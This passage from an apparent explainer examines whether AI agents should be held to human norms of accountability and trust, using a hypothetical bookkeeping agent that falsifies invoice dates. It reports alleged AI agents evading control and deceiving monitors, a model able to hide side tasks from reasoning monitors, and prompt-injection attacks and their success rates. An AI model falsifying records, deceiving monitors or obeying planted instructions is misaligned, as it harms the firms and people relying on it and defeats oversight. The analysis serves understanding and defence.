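So the gap is widest where the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and where people took reasonable care. The altered accounts don't look like such a case, because the firm gave the agent a sales target and the power to edit dates, and managers have long known that this combination tempts human bookkeepers to falsify records.

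Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the people killed, and asks who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a human did it. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits. And if the weapon really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails when the machine chooses the targets.

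The only remaining candidate is the weapon itself. Sparrow considers docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it, but doubts that any of these would be punishment, because punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be of a kind that mattered to us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such weapons.

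Sparrow concludes that using a weapon is unethical if nobody can typically be responsible for the deaths it causes. He doesn't conclude that killing civilians is less bad when a machine does it. He starts from the premise that someone must be able to answer for the killing, and argues that a machine shouldn't be given the job if nobody can. A firm that followed the same reasoning would hold its bookkeeping agent to the ordinary norm against false records, and would take away its permission to edit records if nobody was prepared to answer for the results.

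### Who answers instead

The developer that trained the model, the firm that deployed it and the manager who gave it the task could each answer for the altered accounts. The law already has a way of passing responsibility up a chain like this. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for legal wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If the clerk wrongs the bank by falsifying the figures, the bank can claim from the firm without showing that the firm supervised the clerk badly.

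This is hard to apply directly to AI agents, because vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. A court could extend the doctrine by analogy. Otherwise the bank may have to rely on the general rule of negligence, which the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) summarises as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The bank would then have to show that the firm was careless in choosing, instructing or checking the agent. Other claims, such as one for breach of the loan contract, might avoid this problem. But if the bank can claim only negligence, the firm could have to pay for the clerk's edits and not for identical edits by the agent. This would reward the firm for moving risky work to machines, which is the sort of distortion Abbott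 warns about.

Under the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a defendant in a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*, which mentions misdiagnoses and defamatory text as harms it might cover. The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea to a 1979 observation from IBM that computers can't be accountable. The firm reasons that if computers make decisions anyway, whoever built, modified or deployed them becomes accountable.

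The law is narrower than that reasoning suggests. It doesn't make developers or deployers liable for everything their systems do, or determine how they should divide liability between them. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes that defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. Matthias's elevator manufacturer could therefore make almost the same case as before. It could no longer blame the elevator, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was always the stronger part of its defence.

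Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which he calls "entirely foreseeable". The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and brings claims under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27.

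If the figures are right, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does little to show that the risk was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

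The remedies Bonta wants would do much of what accountability does among humans, but they would hold a company to account. He is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change the company's practices. The penalties alone might not deter a company of OpenAI's size, since 1,000 proven violations by each of the two defendants would come to $5 million. The orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

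Bonta applies ordinary norms to the agents themselves. In a passage that Boone quotes, he uses words for human misconduct, writing that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But he demands money and changes only from OpenAI.

Another approach is to make the agent itself liable, which worries Pope Leo XIV. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech to a Vatican meeting on AI on 30 October, he described machines as tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (English text in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He also called for institutions that can examine and challenge decisions about AI and provide remedies for harm.

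The danger is greater if personhood replaces the firm's liability than if the firm stays liable too. Suppose the law made the bookkeeping agent a legal person with $1,000 in its own account and released the firm from liability. The bank would recover $1,000 of its $30,000, and the firm would keep whatever it had gained. If the law instead required the agent to carry $1 million of insurance and kept the firm liable, the bank might be better off than it is today. Companies are legal persons too, and people who are harmed often find it easier to collect from a company than from an employee. But insurance doesn't address the Pope's concern about the faceless entity, because a borrower or a patient may want a human to explain what happened and take responsibility for it.

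### From "cannot be blamed" to "judge differently"

None of this shows that the agent's conduct should be judged by different norms. People often judge an act by a norm even when nobody can hold the person who did it to account. A diplomat with immunity who drives past a school at 60 miles an hour is still driving dangerously, even though the local police can't prosecute. If the clerk had moved the invoices and died before anyone noticed, nobody could question or dismiss the clerk, but the edits would still be falsification.

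A defender of the different-standard view can answer that the diplomat and the clerk were capable of responsibility, even though no one could hold them to account. An AI agent may lack that capacity altogether. It would then be more like a storm that blows the ledger into a river, and we don't accuse storms of wrongdoing.

Floridi and Sanders defend a position between these two. They argue that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, as long as it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and can adapt. Such an agent is accountable for what it does in the sense that it can be the source of good or evil. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog, which can be the source of a good action without being responsible for it as a person would be. When an artificial agent does harm, they suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting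 it.

"Accountable" means much less here than it does for the clerk. For Floridi and Sanders, people only have to be able to trace the harm to the agent and do something about it. The agent doesn't have to explain itself or compensate anyone. Critics can fairly object that this sets the bar for moral agency too low, since a spam filter that learns from its mistakes might qualify. Still, the proposal gives a reason to doubt the comparison with a storm. Unlike a storm, an AI agent can be instructed to keep accurate records, and it can read a sales target and then change the dates that stand in its way.

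Some judgments do depend on whether the agent can be responsible. Calling the agent dishonest, or saying it betrayed the firm, attributes motives to it that it may not have. But the log, the invoices and the agent's instructions are enough to show that its edits broke the norm for keeping accounts, even if the agent is not to blame. Someone who insists that an act is wrong only if somebody is to blame for it could still say that the firm did wrong by letting its agent produce false accounts, and the assistant would have the same reason not to help.

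The assistant can therefore refuse to use the new dates without deciding who deserves blame. Reporting is different, because a report is partly a request that somebody answer for what happened. A report about the clerk would name the clerk, and the finance manager would ask for the clerk's side of the story. A report that named only the agent would leave out most of what the manager needs. It should also include the model version, the instruction that set the target and the name of whoever gave the agent permission to edit invoices. The person who set the target may have the most to explain, so someone else should receive the report too.

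The assistant should also mention any other copies of the agent. If the firm's eleven other branches use the same agent with the same instructions and target, all of their accounts may need checking. That would make reporting the agent more urgent than reporting a single clerk, even if the agent is blameless.

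## Should an AI agent be trusted as far as a human who behaves the same way?

More figures will arrive next week regardless of what the assistant does about the altered invoices, and it has to decide how many to check. That depends on what the colleague is likely to do next, no matter who was to blame for the last set.

### Trust as a prediction

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of psychology's definition of trust as confidence in someone's reliability, particularly in their doing what they say they will do. On this definition, trust is an estimate that can differ from task to task. For example, we might trust a clerk to add up correctly but not to keep a secret.

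An estimate alone isn't enough for the assistant to decide whether to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "reputation" for an agent's public history of reliability and "trust" for the threshold someone sets privately before handing over a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job.

Suppose that checking a line costs 50 cents and always catches a mistake, and that a missed mistake costs $40 to fix. Checking every line saves money if more than one line in 80 is wrong. With the earlier error rates of one line in 200 for the clerk and one in 50 for the agent, the assistant should check all of the agent's lines and only sample the clerk's. If the error rates were swapped, it should check all of the clerk's lines and only sample the agent's.

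The same rule applies to both colleagues, but the same behaviour may not support the same estimate of their reliability. If the clerk and the agent have each entered 500 lines without a mistake, the assistant's expectations for next week should still depend on what else it knows about clerks and agents.

### What a good record predicts

A clerk who has handled 500 ordinary invoices will probably cope with one in an unfamiliar layout. We know this from long experience of what else people with such skills can do. We have much less experience of AI agents, and their abilities can be uneven in surprising ways.

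In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests from real software projects. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with everything working. Some of the drop is expected, because anyone who succeeds 95% of the time will get through 20 independent requests without a failure only 36% of the time.

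The agents also reported wrong work as finished, and a request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often. When models judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. So a firm learns little by counting the tasks its agent says it has finished. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test human programmers, who also miss their own bugs, so we can't tell from this how much better a human would have done.

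Credentials have a similar weakness. Employers rely on an accounting exam partly because people who pass it usually have skills it doesn't test, such as noticing that an invoice looks odd. A model could pass the same exam without those skills.

Motives also help us predict people. If the clerk gets a bonus for first-quarter sales, the assistant can guess when the clerk will be tempted. An agent gets no bonus, but its training may have given it habits with the same effect, such as pursuing one target at the expense of its other instructions. The firm can't infer these habits from the agent's circumstances, so it has to test for them.

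Asking an agent how much it trusts another agent is not much help. Buyl and colleagues tested conversations between pairs of AI agents running on the same model, using three models that are now old. The trust a model stated on a questionnaire was either barely related or inversely related to how easily its partner could persuade it. Building rapport first also made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments. An assistant should therefore base its estimate of another agent's trustworthiness on evidence from outside the conversation, such as the invoices, and not on how friendly or convincing that agent is.

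A record is also more useful if the worker it describes stays the same. A clerk is much the same on Monday as on Friday, but an agent may have a new model, instructions or tools, any of which could change its error rate. If the developer replaces the model over the weekend, the 500 correct lines are mainly evidence about the old version. On the other hand, evidence about one copy of an agent carries over to other copies. A firm hiring a new clerk has a few references to go on, while a firm starting a new copy of an agent it has used for a year has a year's record.

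### Logs and repeatable tests

In some ways, an agent is easier to trust than a clerk. The firm can log every file the agent opens and every edit it makes, but it may have to rely on the clerk's memory for much of what happened in April.

Before relying on the agent, the firm can also test it repeatedly in a way that would be impossible with a clerk. It can give the version it plans to use a ledger in which honest figures would miss the sales target, check whether the agent changes any dates, and repeat the test 1,000 times. If the agent falsifies nothing in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of falsification under those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

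The main weakness of such tests is that real conditions may differ. Logs also have limits, especially those of a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The accounting software's record of edits doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write, so the assistant should give it more weight than the model's written reasoning.

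### Planted instructions

A prompt injection attack can make an agent with a good record act for an attacker, who hides an instruction in material that the agent will process. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had asked for that.

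Language models are prone to this because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls systems built on them "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can fully remove the risk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to steer 13 models with planted text. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

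Attackers can also try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1% chance of steering Claude Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors', possibly under different safeguards, but the gap is large.

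Text that steers one copy of an AI agent will probably steer many of the others. People fall for forged emails too, but an email that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

The assistant therefore has reason to ask what an agent has read, which it would seldom need to ask about the clerk. An agent that has worked only from the firm's own ledger deserves more trust than the same agent after it has opened 200 emails from strangers, even though its track record is the same.

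### Fast mistakes

An agent can make more mistakes than a human even if it is more accurate, because it works faster. Suppose a clerk enters 200 lines a day and gets one in 200 wrong, while an agent enters 20,000 and gets one in 2,000 wrong. Somebody who reviews the work every evening will find about one mistake by the clerk and ten by the agent.

The firm can deal with this by reviewing the agent's work more often or limiting how much it does between reviews. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests capping the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust and requiring oversight of their work. These limits are compatible with holding agents and humans to the same standard, since a clerk who could enter 20,000 lines a day should face them too.

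### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The assistant could also ask for a second opinion. This helps less if the second reviewer misses the same things as the first.

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

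*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers would miss the flaw by coincidence, and the second is the added chance from shared weaknesses. With *p* = 0.1, both miss it 1% of the time if *r* = 0, 5.5% of the time if *r* = 0.5, and 10% of the time if *r* = 1.

If 200 ledgers each contain a flaw, a reviewer who misses 10% of flaws will let about 20 through. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate reduces this to about 2 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, and to about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If their misses are perfectly correlated, the second reviewer catches none of the remaining 20.

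Recent measurements put the correlation between leading models' errors closer to 0.5 than to 0. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different developers judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

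Choosing models from different developers didn't seem to help much. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. A reviewer also needs to be accurate as well as different. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes, and a panel that mixed the two was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

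Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide four to six independent votes on such tasks. The comparison may favor people, because the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

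The pattern also appears in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so the problem could get worse as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same measure on questions about Colombian law. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

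*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The real gap may be smaller, because measuring each model's error against the same yes-or-no outcome pushes the correlation up, and the human range comes from other research.

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so copies of it may make different mistakes. But a second copy may add less than a different model would. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The experiment was small, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest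 outside model. The second model may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was different.

Using a different model as the reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, fixing 26 failing ones and breaking 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13.

For an assistant, then, agreement from a copy of itself is weak evidence. If the bookkeeping agent runs on the same model and explains why the sales belong in March, the explanation may convince the assistant for the same bad reason it convinced the agent. A delivery note would be better evidence than approval from a third copy. If a copy disagrees, the assistant should find out why, since at least one of them has made a mistake.

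The same reasoning applies to people. Two clerks who trained under the same manager may both have learned to record a sale in the wrong month.

### What humans are owed

How the assistant may gather evidence, and what it may do about a suspicion, depend partly on what it owes the colleague.

A firm might catch more fraud by reading all of a clerk's private messages, but clerks are entitled to some privacy even if it makes them harder to predict. An AI agent probably isn't entitled to keep its log private, but the log may contain messages from customers and staff, whose privacy matters.

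The clerk also has a livelihood to lose. Suppose the evidence makes it 30% likely that the colleague falsified the dates, whether that colleague is the agent or the clerk. That is enough to suspend the agent's permission to edit invoices for a day, because a mistaken suspension does little harm. But if the firm dismissed ten clerks on evidence this weak, about seven of them would be innocent. The firm needs much stronger evidence to dismiss the clerk, and it should hear the clerk's side first.

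Giving the clerk the benefit of the doubt usually means acting as if the clerk is honest until there is strong evidence otherwise. Some people think we owe each other more than this, and that we can wrong a colleague just by believing the worst of them on weak evidence. Even so, the assistant can check the clerk's invoices, especially if it checks everyone's.

When an agent acts for a person, that person may be owed these protections. If an online marketplace blocks a sole trader's agent on a vague suspicion, the trader should get an explanation and a chance to reply.

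It is uncertain whether an agent is owed anything for its own sake, and models' reports about themselves don't settle the question. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, but most often raised the concern that its own reports might not be valid. It often noted that it might be giving positive answers only because of its training, a doubt that would also apply to negative answers.

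People who doubt that AI agents have interests can argue that limits on inspecting or stopping agents would endanger humans for no benefit. Those who think agents may have interests can reply that humans have often overlooked the interests of beings unlike themselves, and that repeating this mistake with AI could affect a very large number of copies of an agent.

Both sides could accept protections that are easy to provide. The firm can save a suspended agent's state instead of deleting it, and ask the agent for an explanation, which would help the investigation anyway. It can also tell the agent about harmful mistakes, a kind of measure Mythos 5.1 tended to prefer when Anthropic asked about its welfare. A right for agents to keep their logs private would be much harder to justify, because it would remove some of the best evidence for trusting them.

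### Is it prejudice to trust AI agents less?

Suppose a firm double-checked every clerk from one country because clerks from there had made more mistakes on average. An accurate clerk from that country could fairly complain about being judged by other people's mistakes. Trusting an agent less because it is an AI looks like the same kind of prejudice.

One reply is that any discount in trust should depend on evidence about the particular system. The results on planted instructions show why a single discount for all AI agents would work badly. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against one model and 53% against another, the same precautions will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

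Cuadron and Gupta's experiments also count against judging work by who produced it. They had agents build on code written by human developers and on code the agents had written themselves, after both had passed the same tests. The agents did almost equally well with either, differing by an average of one percentage point. It mattered much more whether the earlier code had passed the tests.

But the assistant often has to decide how far to trust a system before it has evidence about that system. If it knows only that a new colleague is an AI agent, it can start from what is typical of such agents, as it would start from what is typical of new clerks. It should revise its judgment as it learns more.

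Suppose agents doing this work get one line in 50 wrong on average, and the assistant gives this average as much weight as 500 lines of direct experience, which would contain ten errors. If it then sees a particular agent make ten errors in 2,000 lines, the combined estimate is 20 errors in 2,500 lines, or one in 125. That is better than the one-in-80 threshold from earlier, so the assistant can stop checking every line. After 20,000 lines with 100 errors, the estimate would be about one in 186, close to the agent's observed rate of one in 200. The charge of prejudice would be fair if the assistant still treated the agent as average at that point.

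Even a starting assumption about how far to trust a person can be unjust, because it may add to a history of exclusion or deny them the chance to build a record. AI agents have no obvious parallel to that history. A new agent could also be denied the chance to build a record, but its developer can usually test it and publish the results.

Some precautions are based on how language models work rather than on averages. If every model can mistake the material it reads for instructions, a good record with documents that contain no planted instructions is not enough reason to drop the precautions against those that do.

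### Identifiers and reputation records

The assistant can use evidence about a particular system only if it knows which system it is dealing with. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most agent systems treat every interaction as new and keep no lasting memory of past performance. An agent that has cheated can therefore be treated as a stranger the next time it interacts with the same system.

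Researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing evidence. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites proposals to give AI systems IDs and to create an Agent Name Service, a directory in which agents could find each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a "web of trust", in which others sign credentials confirming that an agent has a specific ability, and a ledger of past work that nobody can alter. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a reputation system for agents that write, review and audit software. Its open problems include how to treat new agents without a record and how to keep up with agents that learn to exploit the system.

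Reputation records can be manipulated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk jobs. The assistant can partly correct for this by considering how difficult and valuable the earlier jobs were.

An operator could also create 100 identities, have them vouch for each other, and abandon any that get a bad reputation. This is known as a Sybil attack. Human sellers can do this too, but software makes it easier. A good record that costs $300 to build is poor protection when a job offers the chance to steal $5,000. Limits on what new identities may handle would help, as would linking each identity to a person or company that has to pay for any losses.

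An identifier is most useful for prediction if it covers whatever affects the agent's behaviour, including the model version, the instructions, the tools and the operator. A change of model should then appear as a break in the agent's record. The assistant could also see whether a colleague that agrees with it runs on the same model. But an identifier can't show what an agent has read recently. If a trusted agent has just opened a stranger's email and now asks to change a supplier's bank details, the assistant should still call the supplier to check.

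## Do people and language models already judge humans and machines differently?

Researchers usually test whether people judge humans and machines differently by describing the same act to two groups and changing only who did it. For example, one group might read that a clerk changed the dates on the invoices, while the other reads that an AI agent did. If the groups rate the act differently, the difference comes from what people believe or feel about clerks and AI agents.

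Researchers have started running these experiments on language models too. Models learn from human writing, so an assistant may have picked up human habits of judgment that nobody chose to give it.

### Accidents and deliberate wrongs

César Hidalgo and his team showed Americans scenarios in which either a human or a machine did something with a bad result. In one, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a tsunami warning system fails to alert a coastal town. Hidalgo writes in *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* (Scientific American) that people were less forgiving of machines than of humans in accidents, especially when someone got hurt. The experiments had 5,903 participants, with 150 to 200 in each condition, according to *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

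Hidalgo's team then built a statistical model to predict how wrong people would find an act from how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Hidalgo summarizes the result as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In the model, wrongness rose almost entirely with harm when people judged machines, but depended on harm multiplied by intention when they judged humans.

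This could make people harsher on machines for accidents and harsher on humans for deliberate harm. Suppose, to simplify, that people score a human's act as harm times intention, and a machine's act as half the harm, whatever the intention. An accident with a harm of 8 and an intention of 0.1 would score 0.8 for a human and 4 for a machine. If the same harm were deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, it would score 7.2 for a human and still 4 for a machine.

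Some evidence on deliberate wrongs fits this pattern. In one study, people rated betrayals and acts of subversion as less bad when an AI agent committed them than when a human did. An early electrical response in participants' brains showed the same difference, so people may start to judge the two differently before they have had much time to reason. The researchers suggested that people see AI agents as having less agency than human adults.

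If this is right, people might judge the agent less harshly than the clerk when they think somebody falsified the invoices, and more harshly when they think it was an honest mistake.

Moral dilemmas fit the pattern less neatly. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem in which a human or a robot can sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot, and they blamed it more than the human for not making it. They seem to have had different ideas about what a robot and a human should do.

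*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports less consistent results. In the first experiment, people gave an AI an average blame rating of about 44 and a human about 32, and the ratings differed little between acting and doing nothing. In the second, people blamed both the AI and the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but didn't blame one significantly more than the other.

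The third experiment used two dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, people gave the AI a blame rating of 44 whether or not it acted, while the human got 48 for acting and 34 for doing nothing. The overall difference in blame between humans and AIs wasn't statistically significant. So the extra blame for the AI in the first experiment may depend heavily on the details of the case, or may be partly due to chance.

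### Blaming all AIs for what one did

When one human or machine behaves badly, people may also draw different conclusions about others of the same kind. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts coworkers' work. In the other, the assistant installs ordinary software and work continues as usual.

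Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely other assistants of the same kind were to behave immorally. Reading about the bad chatbot raised the average rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93. Reading about the bad human raised the average rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. A bad AI still worsened people's opinion of all AIs, but a bad human didn't worsen their opinion of all humans.

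However, participants in the second experiment judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. The first experiment is unclear on this point. Manoli and colleagues write that ratings of the individual's immorality rose more for the chatbot, but the averages they report rose more for the human (from 2.67 to 5.30) than for the chatbot (from 2.63 to 4.53).

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more like each other than humans are because AIs are an outgroup, a group the person judging doesn't belong to. Another possible reason is that people already know a lot about humans in general, so a story about one bad human assistant adds very little to what they know. Most people know much less about AIs, so one story can reasonably change their view of AIs more.

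Generalising from one AI to others is also sometimes correct, for example when the others are copies that share its instructions. But "all AIs" includes systems that have little in common with the one that misbehaved, such as a different company's scheduling software.

People make this kind of inference about competence as well as morality. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. Participants who read about one AI's mistake lowered their opinion of other AIs more than those who read about one human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans. If a firm's agent makes an embarrassing mistake, customers may therefore stop trusting the firm's other agents, including ones that run on a different model.

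### When people blame whoever broke the norm

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and that it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used cases from driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and together contributed to some harm. In the third study, the more participants blamed one of the two, the less they blamed the other.

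Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as acting autonomously. Perceived autonomy could explain some of the disagreement with other studies. If people think a machine only carries out its programming, they may blame its manufacturer instead. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When the decision led to harm, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation. They may have been looking for somebody who could properly be held responsible for the harm.

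Autonomy probably isn't the whole explanation. People judging an accident often have to guess whether the driver could have done better, and they may assume a computer should have reacted faster than a human. They would then be applying the same norm, "take reasonable care", to drivers with different abilities. Participants in the studies by Meier and colleagues had less to guess, because the stories made it clear who had broken a norm.

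The studies may also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Three studies with 628 people in total could easily miss a small difference in how people judge humans and machines. Their results are good evidence that breaking a norm matters more than being a machine, at least in these cases, but weaker evidence that being a machine doesn't matter at all.

Economic games can measure what people think an AI should do separately from how they treat one. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) used two games in which one player offers another a share of some money. The second player must accept the offer in the dictator game but can reject it in the ultimatum game, which leaves both with nothing. People rated an offer of five out of ten as the most appropriate whether or not a language model was involved, though their ratings of some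 other offers differed slightly.

But people may not treat an AI player as they would a human. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which people who knew that the other player was GPT, OpenAI's language model, showed less trust, cooperation and fairness. So people can expect an AI to split money as a human should, without feeling obliged to be as fair in return.

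### How GPT-4 judged driverless cars

Chu and colleagues tested whether language models share the human tendency to blame machines more. They gave crash scenarios to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the results are dated, but the experiments show how hard this kind of bias is to measure.

In one scenario, either the human driver or the automated system causes a partly automated car to kill a pedestrian. In an earlier experiment by Liu and Du, 325 Chinese participants rated the machine's blame at 7.92 out of 10 and the human driver's at 7.42. GPT-4 rated the machine's blame at 9.01 and the human's at 8.30, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two.

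Liu and Du's results could have been in the models' training data, so Chu and colleagues also wrote a new scenario. When another vehicle suddenly changes lane, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. A new sample of 259 people gave an automated vehicle an average blame rating of 6.73 and a human driver 5.24. GPT-4's ratings were 6.72 and 3.80.

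GPT-4's bias was about twice as large as people's when measured in points, but about five times as large in standard deviations (3.05 versus 0.59), which psychologists often use. The second comparison overstates the difference because a single model's answers vary much less than those of 259 different people, so the same gap in points equals more standard deviations.

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. Participants judged how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" in the machine version, but only the driver in the human version. Someone who held humans and machines to the same standard might still blame the manufacturer more, because it has years to test a car and fix its faults, while a driver has a second or two to react.

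Another experiment tested judgments of the driver alone, using four of Hidalgo's scenarios, in which a human-driven or driverless car has an accident because of bad luck, such as a falling tree. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right, each by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it rated the action as less intentional, and in two scenarios it rated the driverless car as less responsible than the human driver. In the models' explanations, the car had no intentions or consciousness, and its developers and operators shared the responsibility. Hidalgo's human participants had rated the driverless car's action as more intentional and the car as more responsible.

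The models therefore didn't simply copy people's answers. An assistant could have good reasons to blame a manufacturer more than a driver, but the higher harm ratings for computer drivers are the hardest to defend, because a falling tree, for example, does the same damage whether a person or a computer is driving.

### Whom models trust

Trust games give a different measure. One player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and can send some of it back or keep it all. Sending more therefore shows more trust, although it can also show generosity.

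Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play this game, and most of them sent more money to humans than to AI agents. For example, Vicuna-33B sent $0.40 more than its usual amount when the researchers described the other player as a human, and $0.84 less when they described it as an AI agent. These models are now very old. They were also role-playing people with invented names, jobs and backgrounds, so the result may partly reflect the models' predictions of how such people would treat an AI.

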